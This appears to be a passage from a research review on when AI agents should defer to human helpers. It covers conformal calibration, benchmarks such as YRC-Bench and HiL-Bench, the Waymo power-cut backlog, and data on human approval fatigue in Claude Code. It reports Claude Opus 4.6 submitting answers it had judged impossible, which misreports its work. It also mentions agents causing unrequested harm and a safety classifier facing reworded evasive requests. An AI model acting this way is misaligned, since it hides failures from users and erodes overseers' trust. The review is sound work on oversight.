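The ranking argument fails if new situations come from a different source than the examples. In the nine-example case, a cutoff of 0.35 might be too high in a city where the model is usually less confident in the right action. The chance that the set contains the right action could then fall to any level, and the robot would get no warning.

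Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, measured this effect on software agents that follow directions through scanned buildings. Like KnowNo, their method calibrates on the worst step of each route, so the steps within a route can depend on one another. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the method included the right action at every step of a route almost exactly as often as intended. In unfamiliar buildings, it did so less often than intended in five of six combinations of navigation model and dataset.

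Asking still helped there. One agent succeeded 71.2% of the time without help, 91.1% when it asked at 32.3% of steps, and 98.8% when it asked at 68.7%. But the simulator answered every question perfectly, and the guarantee doesn't cover routes that the answers have changed.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) relaxes the condition by using a version of conformal prediction that remains valid if the difference between calibration and deployment stays below a bound known beforehand. A larger bound makes the method more cautious and can require more calibration data. The bound is also difficult to know for a road that no one has driven yet.

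Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, combine this robust version with a generative model of the environment. The added caution allows for differences between the generated data and reality. The authors report safe motion planning under several kinds of change, but only in a simulator.

Another approach is to keep adjusting the cutoff during deployment. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, update it each time the helper gives an answer:

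q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ/p_t)(err_t − α).

Here α is the acceptable failure rate, γ is a step size, and p_t is the probability of getting an answer at that step. The error err_t is 1 if the robot's set left out the helper's action and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and p_t = 0.5, a failure raises q by 0.09 and a success lowers it by 0.01. A higher q means larger sets and more questions. In one test, a person taught a robot arm to wipe in a straight line and then switched to a zigzag, and the robot began asking for more help.

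This rule achieves the intended failure rate in the long run for any sequence of situations, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, give a guarantee for a limited number of rounds. Their setting also suits a deployed agent well, because in each round the system either acts or asks, and never learns whether the actions it took alone were right. It asks at random in a share T^(−1/3) of rounds and uses the answers to choose among M possible cutoffs. On average, the share of all rounds in which it acts with the right answer in its set is at least

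β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where β is a level that the engineers choose. With β = 0.95 and six cutoffs, this is 91% over a million rounds, with queries in 1% of them. Over 1,000 rounds, it is only 58%, with queries in 10%.

They tested the method on a classifier that sorts requests to a language model into 14 safety categories. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary requests to 59% on requests reworded to evade it. The method queried in about 5% of rounds and stayed above its guaranteed minimum on both kinds of request. However, the proof assumes that the sequence of situations is fixed in advance, whereas a car's actions affect what it meets next.

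These online guarantees also limit only the average failure rate, so a system can fail often early on and make up for it later. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) instead studies how much larger the prediction sets must be to keep the failure rate below its limit after every round. This stricter requirement still allows some failures, which could all happen in the same kind of situation, such as near ambulances.

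### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take a third approach. As in MOReL's pessimistic MDP, the agent plans for bad outcomes, but it considers many possible models of the world and weights them by how well they fit its experience. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β, then picks the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

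For example, suppose an agent has three models and two possible actions:

| Action | Reward in model A (90% probable) | Reward in model B (8%) | Reward in model C (2%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pull over | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers only models A and B, so it drives on. With β = 0.99, it also considers C, which lowers the worst case for driving on to 0, so it pulls over.

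To decide whether to let the helper act, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the helper, according to the probability it assigns them. It uses these models to estimate the reward the helper would earn. The agent defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the helper and that its probability of deferring tends to zero. They also prove a safety result. For any event in a broad class that has never happened before, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

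1 − (1 − β)/(c·w).

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true model of the world, and wc is its initial probability for an altered model, which matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, the agent can't tell the two models apart from experience, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps considering the altered one. In that model, causing the event is worth nothing, so the agent does something else or defers to the helper.

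The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but the required pessimism can be extreme. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, β must be 0.99999 to make the probability 99%.

The agent is also idealised. Computing the probabilities of all the models is feasible only when the set of models is very simple. The results on performance and deferring hold in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach it.

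The safety result doesn't cover the ambulance either, because the agent has to be able to recognise the event from its own record of observations, rewards and actions. If passing an ambulance and passing a white van leave the same record, the agent can only treat "driving on beside a large white vehicle" as the event to avoid, and that event is no longer unprecedented once the helper has driven past a van.

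## How well agents recognise that they need help

To ask for help at the right moment, an agent needs a signal that distinguishes that moment from others. The easiest signals to obtain come from the agent itself, such as its confidence or how unfamiliar its observation looks. In tests, asking based on these signals has often worked little better than asking at random.

### Asking after the mistake

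*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. In the test version the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ran straight past it. A second agent, trained on the test version, acted as the helper.

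The researchers first had the agent ask for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. They tried five measures of uncertainty, such as the probability of the policy's most likely action. All five worked better than never asking, even at low query rates. But the agent rarely asked when it came to the coin. It mostly asked at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, after it had already made its mistake.

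They then tried novelty detection with Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and flags any that land far from it. This worked better than using confidence, especially when the detector used the policy's internal features instead of the raw image. Yet the agent's requests still had no connection with the appearance of the coin. An agent that asked at random, equally often, did significantly better than agents that relied on confidence and about as well as those that relied on novelty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests came earlier in the level, while the helper could still guide the agent to the coin.

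To see how much room for improvement remained, the researchers trained two coordinators in the test version itself. Each learned from rewards whether the agent or the helper should act at each step, and both did far better than every other method. The first received the raw image. It called the helper 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal features, and it called the helper more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). It had learned to call the helper near ledges, where the coin often was. They conclude that the agent's internal features did not represent the coin at all.

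The second coordinator had no feature for the coin, but it learned from results that help was valuable near ledges. A blind-spot predictor is meant to work the same way, and can learn, for example, that large white vehicles are risky. A coordinator can't find such a correlate from confidence or novelty, because neither uses information about which actions turned out badly.

### Nineteen environments and no clear winner

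CoinRun is one game with one kind of failure. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader test called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". A novice agent masters easier tasks and then faces harder ones alongside an expert. At each step, a coordination policy decides which of them acts, so the expert can take control for one step or many. The novice never practises with the expert beforehand and can't observe how the expert makes decisions.

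On every step where the expert acts, the reward is

r = R − α·R̄.

On steps where the expert acts, the reward is R − αR̄, where R is the ordinary reward for the action, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the size of the deduction for help. On other steps, the reward is R. Suppose the expert earns 10 in an average episode of 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2. With α = 0.5, each step of help reduces the reward by 0.1, so an agent that always hands over ends up with 10 − 5 = 5. If the novice would earn 4 alone, but 8 with the expert acting on 10 of the 50 steps, the reward with help is 8 − 1 = 7. The benchmark repeats the test at six values of α and combines the results into one score, the area under the curve.

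The 19 environments are three grid mazes, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. The test versions have larger mazes, harder levels, or objects in new shapes and colours. Danesh and colleagues compared three kinds of signal:

- **Output confidence**, in five versions similar to those in the CoinRun study. The expert takes over when confidence falls below a threshold.
- **Novelty**, measured with Deep SVDD on raw observations, the novice's internal features, its action probabilities, or combinations of these.
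- **Chance**, with the expert taking over at random at a tuned rate.

The researchers chose thresholds without the expert or the harder tasks by simulating the test on the training tasks. A deliberately undertrained copy of the novice stood in for the novice, and the real novice stood in for the expert.

Asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several of the 19 environments, and confidence significantly outperformed novelty in 10. No method came first in more than three environments, but this is weak evidence on its own, because 23 methods were compared in only 19 environments and many were close variants of one another. Stronger evidence comes from an oracle, a coordinator that Danesh and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks with the real expert. It did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 environments.

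Choosing the thresholds with the real expert on the real test tasks improved results very little in most environments, so poorly chosen thresholds were not the main problem. Danesh and colleagues blame the simplicity of the rules, which compare one number with one cutoff. But only the oracle had practice with the expert on the test tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the other methods did worse because their rules were simple or because they lacked that practice.

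One result suggests that both played a part. In a task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, an oracle coordinator received only the novice's action probabilities and learned from results which patterns in them came before a failure. It scored 0.83, while the best method without such training scored 0.73. The novice's outputs therefore contained useful information that a fixed cutoff didn't extract.

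### What an agent's own confidence can reveal

Confidence measures how clearly the policy prefers one action to the others, so it is useful when an agent in difficulty has no clear preference. In YRC-Bench, a rule based on confidence performed nearly as well as the oracle in three environments: a maze where the novice has to cross a gap in a field of lava, a larger maze with a locked door, and a climbing game with unfamiliar gaps.

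A blind spot like the ambulance does not lower an agent's confidence, so high confidence is not evidence that the agent can safely act alone, though low confidence is still a reason to ask for help. YRC-Bench probably makes confidence look like a more reliable guide to when to ask than it is, because most of its environments become harder without hiding a feature from the novice.

In 15 of the 19 environments, the oracle coordinators also did better with raw observations than with only the novice's internal features or outputs. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to do a task alone doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract. This is a reason to give a blind-spot predictor the sensor data directly, because the policy may have discarded information that matters, though this won't help if the sensors never recorded that information.

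### Instructions with something missing

Language-model agents face a related problem when their instructions leave something out. For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could already do, and added flaws to the instructions. The 300 tasks contain 1,131 of these flaws, called "blockers". In 42% of them, a necessary value is missing, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern California schools that names southern ones.

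The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. Another language model checks whether each question targets a registered blocker. If it does, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Guessing rarely works, because the researchers kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without the tool.

Most blockers become apparent only after work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it had access to the databases, but only 11% when it had just the instructions.

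The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target a blocker) with recall (the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 4/5 = 80% and its precision is 4/50 = 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%.

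Ask-F1 penalises indiscriminate asking, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake is compared with an unnecessary question. An agent that asks one relevant question about the same task and guesses the rest has 100% precision and 20% recall. Its Ask-F1 is 33%, much higher than the first agent's, though it leaves four blockers unresolved. If each question counts as a loss of 2 and each unresolved blocker as a loss of 100, the first agent loses 200 and the second loses 402. For a system where mistakes are serious, precision and recall are more informative separately than combined in Ask-F1.

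In this table, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
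| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Pass rates fell so far partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass a task. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently, would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Over three attempts, it would have about a 36% chance of doing so at least once, close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

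### Three ways of failing to ask

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts, and each family of models had a characteristic pattern.

The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing that they were missing information. In a task about mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. Having the ask_human tool made little difference to these models, which asked fewer than two questions per task on average.

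Claude Opus 4.6 more often detected a problem and then failed to act on it. On database tasks, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway. It also explored at length without taking the decisive step.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, most of them irrelevant and generally too broad. The answers still helped it act. When it couldn't ask questions, 56% of its failures in using other tools came from never making the critical call, compared with 18% when it could. Most of the remaining failures came from calls with the wrong content.

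A better detector of uncertainty would help agents that fail to detect problems much more than agents that detect a problem and carry on. The latter need a rule that makes them ask a question when they detect a problem, and the threshold in a blind-spot system serves as that rule.

### Training a model to ask

The researchers also trained an open-weight model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it received a further reward equal to the share of blockers it had found.

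This reward implies a version of the cost rule. With four blockers, finding one more adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward. A question with probability p of finding one is worth asking if 0.55p exceeds 0.1(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 15%. The reward therefore favours asking even when the question is probably irrelevant.

After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model had better precision, recall and pass rates on 30 new tasks of the same kind. It also improved on the other kind of task, but by less. Trinh and colleagues take this transfer as evidence that the model learned a general skill, not tricks specific to databases or code.

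Instructions can also change how often a model asks. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran the same kind of task in commercial coding software. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks with its default settings. When the instructions insisted that it would fail unless it asked, its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt and it passed 53%. The best instructions for Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, raised its pass rate only from 3% to 15%. Trinh, Luu and colleagues conclude that the weak point is knowing when to ask. The Codex result suggests that reluctance to ask was also a large part of the problem, since the same model found many more of the gaps once it was told to ask.

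Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, the top scores on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, were 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 77.3 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 76.0 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0. The leaderboard doesn't label these scores, but they appear to be the percentage of all tasks passed within three attempts. Some older models score higher there than in the April paper (38.3 against 24 for Claude Opus 4.6), so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. On the leaderboard alone, the best models pass about twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. Since guessing seldom works, they must be getting far more of the answers they need, though the pass rate doesn't measure how many needless questions they ask.

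### Missing instructions are not missing features

High scores on HiL-Bench don't show that a model would detect a blind spot caused by a missing feature. An agent can find a blocker in HiL-Bench by reading its material carefully, for example by noticing that "quick pit stop" has no definition. But if a car receives the same observation from an ambulance and a white car, nothing in its input reveals that the two differ.

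The benchmark case is closer to that of an agent that can perceive a relevant feature but has learned to ignore it. GPT-5.4's input included the word "mentorship", but the model acted as if the word were irrelevant, much as the CoinRun agent acted as if the coin were irrelevant.

Some of the lessons carry over. Detecting a problem and acting on it are separate skills, so engineers should measure both. They should also count missed problems and needless questions separately. Feedback on whether each question was useful can teach an agent when to ask, just as a helper's objections can train a predictor.

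### Learning when to consult a stronger model

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, October 2026) applied this principle to a cheap language model that can consult a more capable one. The cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, does the work. The advisor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives written guidance but never takes over, so each consultation is a query. A separate controller, ARIA, decides when to consult the advisor. It does not use the cheap model's confidence, whereas Shaikh's small model used its own estimated chance of success to decide when to hand over.

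ARIA can call the advisor before each new instruction, when progress stalls, and just before the final answer. It describes the situation with three facts:

- the stage of the work (four possibilities)
- whether there is no output yet, clean output or a visible error (three)
- whether the advisor has already given guidance on this task (two)

This makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. In each one, ARIA learns from completed training tasks whether consulting or staying silent leads to the higher average return, which is

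G = Y − λ(c̄/Δ)N.

Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and N is the number of consultations. c̄ is the average cost of one consultation, Δ is the average cost per task of consulting at every opportunity, and λ sets how heavily consultations are penalised. If an agent that consults at every opportunity does so four times per task, c̄/Δ is 1/4. With the main setting of λ = 0.10, each consultation lowers the score by 0.025, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points.

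Sowietzki and colleagues tested ARIA on programming (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and customer service (τ²-bench), with at most four consultations per task. The table gives success rates and total costs:

| When the advisor is consulted | Programming | Command line | Customer service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
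| When the coordinating model chooses | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| At random | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| By fixed rules | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| At every opportunity, up to four | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| When ARIA chooses | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Stronger model does all the work | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

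ARIA closed between 44% and 81% of the gap between the two models, at less than half the cost of using the stronger model throughout. In programming, much of the gain came from when ARIA asked for advice. Asking at random used nearly as many consultations (2.53 per task against ARIA's 2.78) but solved 20 percentage points fewer tasks. On the more varied command-line tasks, ARIA did no better than fixed rules, though it cost a little less.

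When the coordinating language model could decide for itself when to ask for help, it asked rarely and late. It averaged 0.41 consultations per programming task, and 77% of them came in the final third of the work, compared with 47% for ARIA. The CoinRun agent that asked only at the wall was similarly late.

However, ARIA learns where advice helps on average and doesn't detect individual mistakes. It makes the same decision for any two tasks at the same stage with clean output and no earlier advice, even if one is going well and the other is about to fail. In programming, more than half of its consultations came just before the final answer, while in customer service 82% came late in the work but before that point. ARIA's description of each task is crude, yet it led to better decisions than the model's own judgement, which suggests that the model's judgement was poor.

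An agent that asks for help at the right time may still not use it. In programming tasks, 58% of ARIA's failures occurred mainly because the cheap model ignored the advice it received. Human reviewers checked a sample and confirmed that the model had received relevant advice but hadn't acted on it. The agents in the blind-spot experiments avoid this problem by always taking the helper's action, which is sensible only if the helper is reliable.

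### Learning from past interventions by people

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used records of human help to train a robot that explores unknown terrain. When the robot gets stuck, a remote operator can direct it to a new point on the map. A neural network learned from 134 simulated runs to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention. It also learned when alerting the operator would lead to the best long-run result.

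The second prediction matters because a robot gains little by asking for help where operators usually can't free it. In simulation, the full method explored more ground than a rule that applied fixed cutoffs to the two predictions (232 square metres against 219 with simulated expert operators).

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions each, while also checking objects it had detected:

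| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |

The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. The learned policy produced fewer alerts and better results, which is good evidence that a predictor trained on past interventions can work outside a simulator. However, Jiang and colleagues didn't test random alerts on the real robot, and they used the area explored as the training signal. Getting stuck reduces the area explored, but a measure of progress like this wouldn't detect a car that holds up an ambulance while making good progress itself.

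### Comparing the signals

These results make it possible to compare an agent's confidence, the novelty of its observations and a predictor trained on a helper's feedback:

| Signal | What it requires | If the agent lacks the feature | If the agent perceives but ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own confidence | Only the policy | Misses the blind spot | Usually misses it, or reacts after the mistake |
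| Novelty | Data from training | Misses the blind spot unless something else looks new | May detect it in raw observations, along with harmless changes |
| Feedback-trained predictor | Labels from real situations | Can flag it if a visible feature correlates with it | Can learn the feature itself |

Confidence and novelty are attractive signals for deciding when to ask for help because they need no helper before deployment. In *When to ASK* (2026), the agent estimates its uncertainty by running its own network repeatedly with random parts switched off. It consults a language model when the results indicate that it lacks experience with similar observations, and otherwise follows its policy. This is reasonable for unfamiliar situations, but not for blind spots that look familiar.

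*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a method that looks for a series of unusual observations together with high uncertainty about what to do. The method needs only a few successful runs for calibration. But it uses the policy's own internal features to measure how unusual an observation is, so it can miss anything the policy has learned to discard. If the uncertainty signal depends on the same missing information, both signals will fail together.

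Of the three, only a predictor trained on feedback receives evidence about mistakes the agent can't detect. In CoinRun, the closest thing to a direct comparison, coordinators that learned from results far outperformed those that relied on confidence or novelty. But the learned coordinators had extensive training in the test version, whereas a real helper can supply only a limited number of labels and, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues found, may leave some dangerous states unlabelled.

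In such states, the agent can use novelty to check the predictor. If an observation is unlike everything the helper has labelled, there is little reason to trust the predictor's low estimate, and the agent can ask anyway. The agent would ask more often, but the extra questions would come where the predictor has the least evidence.

Some random queries are also worthwhile because they can reveal blind spots that none of the signals detect, but they find rare ones slowly. If one large white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance and the car asks at random in 1% of its encounters with these vehicles, it will ask beside an ambulance about once in every 100,000 encounters. A supervised drive through an area where ambulances are common would provide the same label much sooner.

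## What too much deference costs

Extra questions catch some of an agent's mistakes, but they also cause delays, such as the few seconds a driver needs to take over or the minutes a robotaxi spends waiting at a junction. They take up people's attention too, because a person who is answering one question can't answer another. People who get too many questions may also start approving things without looking. And in some states the agent does better than the helper, so deferring replaces a right action with a wrong one.

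In the cost rule, c, the cost of a query, includes delay and attention. Careless approval and human error contribute to e, the chance that the helper's answer is wrong. Both can rise with the number of questions.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm it is safe to go, and they wait until they get an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the slow answers added to congestion on already jammed streets.

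According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

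A system that relies on remote staff can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They can keep up with 18 a minute, but at 30 a minute the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A blind-spot predictor could cause such a backlog, because cars with the same software raise the same false alarms. If something unusual happens across a whole city, they all request help at once.

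The backlog also delayed emergency staff. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff were once on hold for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had slowed the hotline. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

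Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and acknowledges that they needed refining to match the size of its fleet. It now alerts staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This may also reduce the cars' risk of error, because information about a power cut makes the meaning of a dark signal less uncertain.

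These accounts don't show how many of the 1,593 stops came from waiting for an answer. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Neither of its accounts gives the number of requests or how often an answer changed what the car would have done. Without the last figure, nobody outside the company can judge whether the checks prevented enough mistakes to justify the delays.

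### One person and several agents

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models software agents that share one person's attention. Each agent has its own task, such as making a purchase for a manager, but lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, the agent can search old records for this information, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or wait.

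The agent can also submit a question and keep searching or working until the answer arrives. If a search succeeds first, the agent withdraws the question. The person is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the total penalty for unfinished tasks, searches, interruptions and answers.

Searching becomes less promising with each failure. If g is the probability that the records contain the answer, and α is the probability that one search finds it when it is there, the chance of success after k failures is

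q(k) = gα(1 − α)^k / (1 − g + g(1 − α)^k).

With g = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 21% after one failure and 2% after five.

An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner than an idle one, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer but not while it searches. In one of the paper's examples, adding one unit of other work changes the best first move from searching to asking, which raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number of answers the person gives while lowering the total cost. So a low query rate is not good evidence that an agent uses people's time well.

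### Why agents can't be ranked separately

Wang and colleagues prove that no scoring rule for sharing a person's attention is always optimal if each score depends only on the agent's own task and the person's availability and cost per answer. Such a rule might score each waiting question by how urgent its task is and how likely a search is to succeed, with the highest score answered first.

Their proof uses three agents with no other work. The person is always available, and a single search settles whether the records contain the answer. Each period of delay costs 4 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The chance that the records contain the answer is 75% for A, 10% for B and zero for C. These are the expected total costs:

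| Agents waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the cost of the first period is the same in either order. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail, but waiting another period for B adds little to the total. The expected further cost is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, where the 1.1 includes 0.1 for the question and answer. If the person answers B first, it is 0.25 × 4.1 = 1.025, so A should go first.

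When C joins, 90% of the time answering A first leaves both B and C waiting for the person. If B is answered first, 75% of the time only C is left waiting, because A has probably found its own answer. B should now go first, although nothing about A or B has changed. A score that depends only on each agent's own task therefore can't give the right order both with and without C.

### Putting a price on shared attention

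An exact solution has to consider every combination of the agents' situations, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Wang and colleagues' pairwise policy solves only small problems exactly. It calculates V_i, the lowest expected cost of task i if it had a person to itself, and V_ij, the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they share one. The difference,

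Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j,

is the price of sharing. For example, suppose two agents can do nothing but wait for an answer, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the more urgent question first, so the other waits two extra periods on average and Δ_ij is 2.

The policy estimates the total future cost by adding the separate costs and all the pairwise prices. In each period it picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. Wang and colleagues compared it with other rules on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks:

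| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | |
| Same method without the prices of sharing | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18% to 31% are therefore relative to three crude rules. Most of the gain came from sensibly weighing searching against asking within each task. Accounting for the agents' shared use of the person added only about 1%, but it mattered more when more agents competed for the person's help. In a separate simulation, the extra saving from this step rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

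The researchers also had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out procurement tasks in groups of four. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the prices of sharing saved 11.2% on average. Savings varied widely across the ten groups tested, but the average was close to the 9.4% that the model predicted. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy cost exactly the same as always asking.

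In this model every answer is correct, and no agent acts on a guess. The savings therefore come from less delay and better use of attention, and don't reflect the effect of careless answers. Each agent also knows that it lacks something, while an agent in a blind spot may not know this.

### Approving by habit

Coding agents provide a much larger record of how people respond to frequent requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, though people can also reject a plan because they prefer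 another approach.

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study measured. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

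The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the results to support replacing the requests with the classifier, and didn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the study. Still, a refusal rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is very low.

The testers also caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. Anthropic's figures imply that the testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the classifier blocked (15%). In Shi and colleagues' comparison of people with an AI model, people also helped least where the model was weakest.

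Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those where the classifier made the decisions. Users chose which mode to work in, so some of the difference may be due to different users or tasks.

People may keep supervising an agent after they stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking every action to watching and stepping in. The data can't show whether people stepped in soon enough,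 and users who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who leave early.

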